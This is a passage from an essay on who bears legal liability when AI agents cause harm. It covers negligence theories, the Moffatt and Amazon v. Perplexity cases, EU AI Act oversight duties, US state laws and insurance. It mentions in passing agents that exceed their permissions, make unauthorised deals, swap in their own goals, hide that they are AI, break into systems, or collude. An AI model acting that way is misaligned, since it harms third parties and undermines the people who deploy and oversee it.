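If the law treats an AI agent as a tool, any liability falls on the people and companies involved with it. A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm of a foreseeable kind. Much depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would buy this sponsorship from this businessman, but it was foreseeable that an agent with an email account and no spending limit would sometimes promise money.

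Yao accepts the broader description but points out that it doesn't divide the blame among several companies. He proposes that courts use the agent's log to examine the harmful step and ask whether it served the user's goal, whether it fell within the agent's permissions, and whether it was risky enough to need confirmation.

A user who sets only the goal would then resemble a client who hires an independent contractor and normally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would move to the developer or deployer. Yao compares an agent that replaces the user's goal with another to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from work so large that the employer is no longer responsible. In that case, the developer would be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for a defective design.

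The comparison with a contractor has a weakness. It is fair that a client isn't liable for a builder's methods partly because an injured neighbour can sue the builder. Someone harmed by an AI agent would have to sue a software company, perhaps in another country, and prove what was wrong with a product they never used.

Yao's standard of care also requires agents to get confirmation before irreversible or costly actions. That could make the user who clicks to confirm another moral crumple zone. Yao partly guards against this by giving weight only to informed and specific consent, and by letting courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging.

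Yao explains that California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't determine which of them should pay.

A product liability claim does not require proof of carelessness. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can apply to defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive is of limited help to businesses because it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes data used for professional purposes. A company in PocketOS's position, or a factory whose agent overpaid for freight, would have to rely on its contracts or on other law.

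### Contracts that no person read

People have made contracts through software for decades, such as when an online shop automatically accepts an order. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool of whoever uses it.

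So the Davos organisers would not lose merely because Heyneman was asleep. A harder question is whether he had authorised the deal, or had led them to believe he had. Their case would be stronger if the agent wrote from Heyneman's address and in his name than if it introduced itself as an assistant that could only make enquiries.

Mistakes in an agent's deals also raise the question of whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court found was a breach of contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be of little use for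 a language model, because the developer knows almost nothing about the deals the model will later negotiate.

### What courts have decided

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. This was wrong, although the chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy. According to the tribunal, the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

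Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost $979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It did not examine how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, because Air Canada had provided no information about this. For a company that keeps no such evidence, negligence may work almost like strict liability, under which a company is liable even if it took reasonable care.

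The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Other rulings extend the picture in different directions:

- In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US court sanctioned lawyers who had filed invented cases from ChatGPT and went on defending them. They were not a moral crumple zone, because they could have looked up every case.
- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let a discrimination claim proceed in 2024 against a company whose AI screened job applicants. Insure Your Agent's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* describes the theory that Workday could be directly liable as the employers' agent. The legal agent in that theory is the company, not its software.
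- A German court held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries, as Willison (2026) noted in June.

The case closest to the agents in use today is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser assistant shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, and Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws. In March 2026, a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to rule on how such laws apply to AI agents.

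Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how Perplexity's assistant worked. The assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The result might be different for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and visits Amazon from there, although the customer would notice no difference.

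The ruling was preliminary, concerned an agent acting at its user's direction, and left open claims for breach of contract and other civil wrongs. Courts have not yet decided whether a company must honour a deal that its language-model agent made against instructions, how to split a loss between developer and deployer, or who pays when agents from several companies cause harm together. Settlements may keep some of these questions open for years, since a company that expects to lose has good reason to avoid a precedent.

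### What the EU requires

Courts mostly act after a loss, while regulation can require precautions beforehand. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed binding example, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that matches invoices to orders probably would not, even if its errors could lose far more money.

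The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Once the duties apply, Article 14 will require the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override it, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 will require the deployer to monitor the system, suspend it if serious risks arise, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

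Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between these two articles. A provider may specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. For example, a provider could recommend that two people approve every rejection of a job applicant, but the deployer could instead appoint one trained person to watch a dashboard.

General-purpose agents are also hard to classify. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the other documents suggest such uses. A customer who repurposes a general office agent for recruitment can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly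 40% of 106 uses of AI.

Makers of the tools that agents use mostly fall outside the Act. So does much of what happens between agents, because the Act assigns duties system by system. Providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system, but after an accident involving three companies' agents, each company may have only part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information already collected under the Act, for example in the EU's AI Office. People who suffer harm can't sue under the Act itself, so they have to rely on the liability rules described above.

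Developers of the most capable models have separate obligations, including to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet them. It goes further than the Act on groups of agents by listing collusion and failed coordination between AI systems among the sources of risk. However, it leaves developers to choose most of the safeguards. Twenty-four developers had signed it when Gardhouse and colleagues revised their paper in July, and Meta had refused.

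The EU began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates leading models had 36 staff. METR, which mainly studies one group of risks, has about 30. The Commission is using its new powers nonetheless, and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

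### American laws and voluntary frameworks

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. This approach avoids classifying each use, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that it can miss capable agents from smaller companies.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As The Paypers explained in November, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

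These laws target severe, large-scale harm, so an agent that overspends on freight would not trigger them. Short reporting deadlines help only after someone notices the incident, and Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It fits ordinary business use much better than the American laws do and discusses systems of several agents, but an injured supplier can't enforce it.

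In the United States, NIST's work on voluntary standards for agents is at an early stage. Such standards can still gain legal force indirectly if customers write them into contracts or a court uses them to judge what reasonable care requires.

| Instrument | Status | Single agents or groups? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Single systems |
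| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Models, with some attention to groups |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers' models; no specific duties for groups |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, audits from 2028 | As in California |
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | Both, mainly within one organisation |
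| NIST's agent standards | Voluntary, in development | Both, including agents that deal with outsiders |

The Australian framework, also voluntary, covers groups of agents most extensively. None of the binding laws specifies who must act when agents with different owners cause a problem together.

### Who should bear the loss?

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would then answer for its AI's statements as it does for an employee's. Strict liability would go further and make deployers pay damages even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The case for both rules is that the deployer chooses the agent's job and permissions, profits from its work, and is the easiest party for a victim to find. If companies could avoid liability by blaming the AI, they would also have a reason to replace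 employees with software that takes less care.

Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses, such as AI doctors and lawyers, may become unprofitable: "We're OK with this outcome." A better objection concerns fairness between companies. A small firm can't retrain the model it rents, and a liability cap may limit what it recovers to a year's fees when the model was at fault.

That objection supports duties on developers, who know most about how their models fail and can correct a fault for every customer at once. But a developer can't see which permissions a factory has given its agent. If it had to pay for every misuse of those permissions, it would probably restrict or stop selling useful products. Rules such as SB 53 avoid this by requiring disclosure instead of payment, but disclosure doesn't compensate people who have already lost money.

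Compulsory insurance would pay victims even if the deployer is bankrupt. Insurers could charge less to companies that cap their agents' spending and keep good logs. The difficulty is that agents' failures may be correlated. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $10 million, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than $2 million or $3 million. If all the companies use one model with one hidden fault, the average is still $10 million, but it could come from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion in a single year. An insurer would need far more capital to cover that, and it has little past data for estimating the risk.

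Existing law has the advantage that judges can adapt it to facts no legislator foresaw. The tribunal in *Moffatt* needed no new statute to reject Air Canada's argument. But that dispute took 15 months to produce an award of $812, and many people would have given up. Each ruling also decides only the facts before it, and the one in *Amazon v. Perplexity* depended on the route the data took.

When one company's agent causes an ordinary loss to an outsider, the most workable arrangement seems to be for the deployer to compensate the outsider first. The deployer can then recover from a developer or toolmaker whose part was defective. This leaves the job of working out which part failed to the companies that hold the logs and contracts. The arrangement would require limits on the liability caps in those contracts, and probably insurance for small deployers.

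The arrangement works less well for groups of agents. Suppose that three factories' agents each send a supplier 1,000 requests a minute, and the supplier's server fails at 2,500. No agent would have caused the failure alone, and no factory knew about the other two. Yao points to an American rule that makes people liable for harm they cause together, but that rule generally requires a common plan or substantial help with someone else's wrongdoing. The three agents never exchanged a message, so they meet neither condition. The supplier could have capped each customer's requests, so a court might well leave it with the loss.
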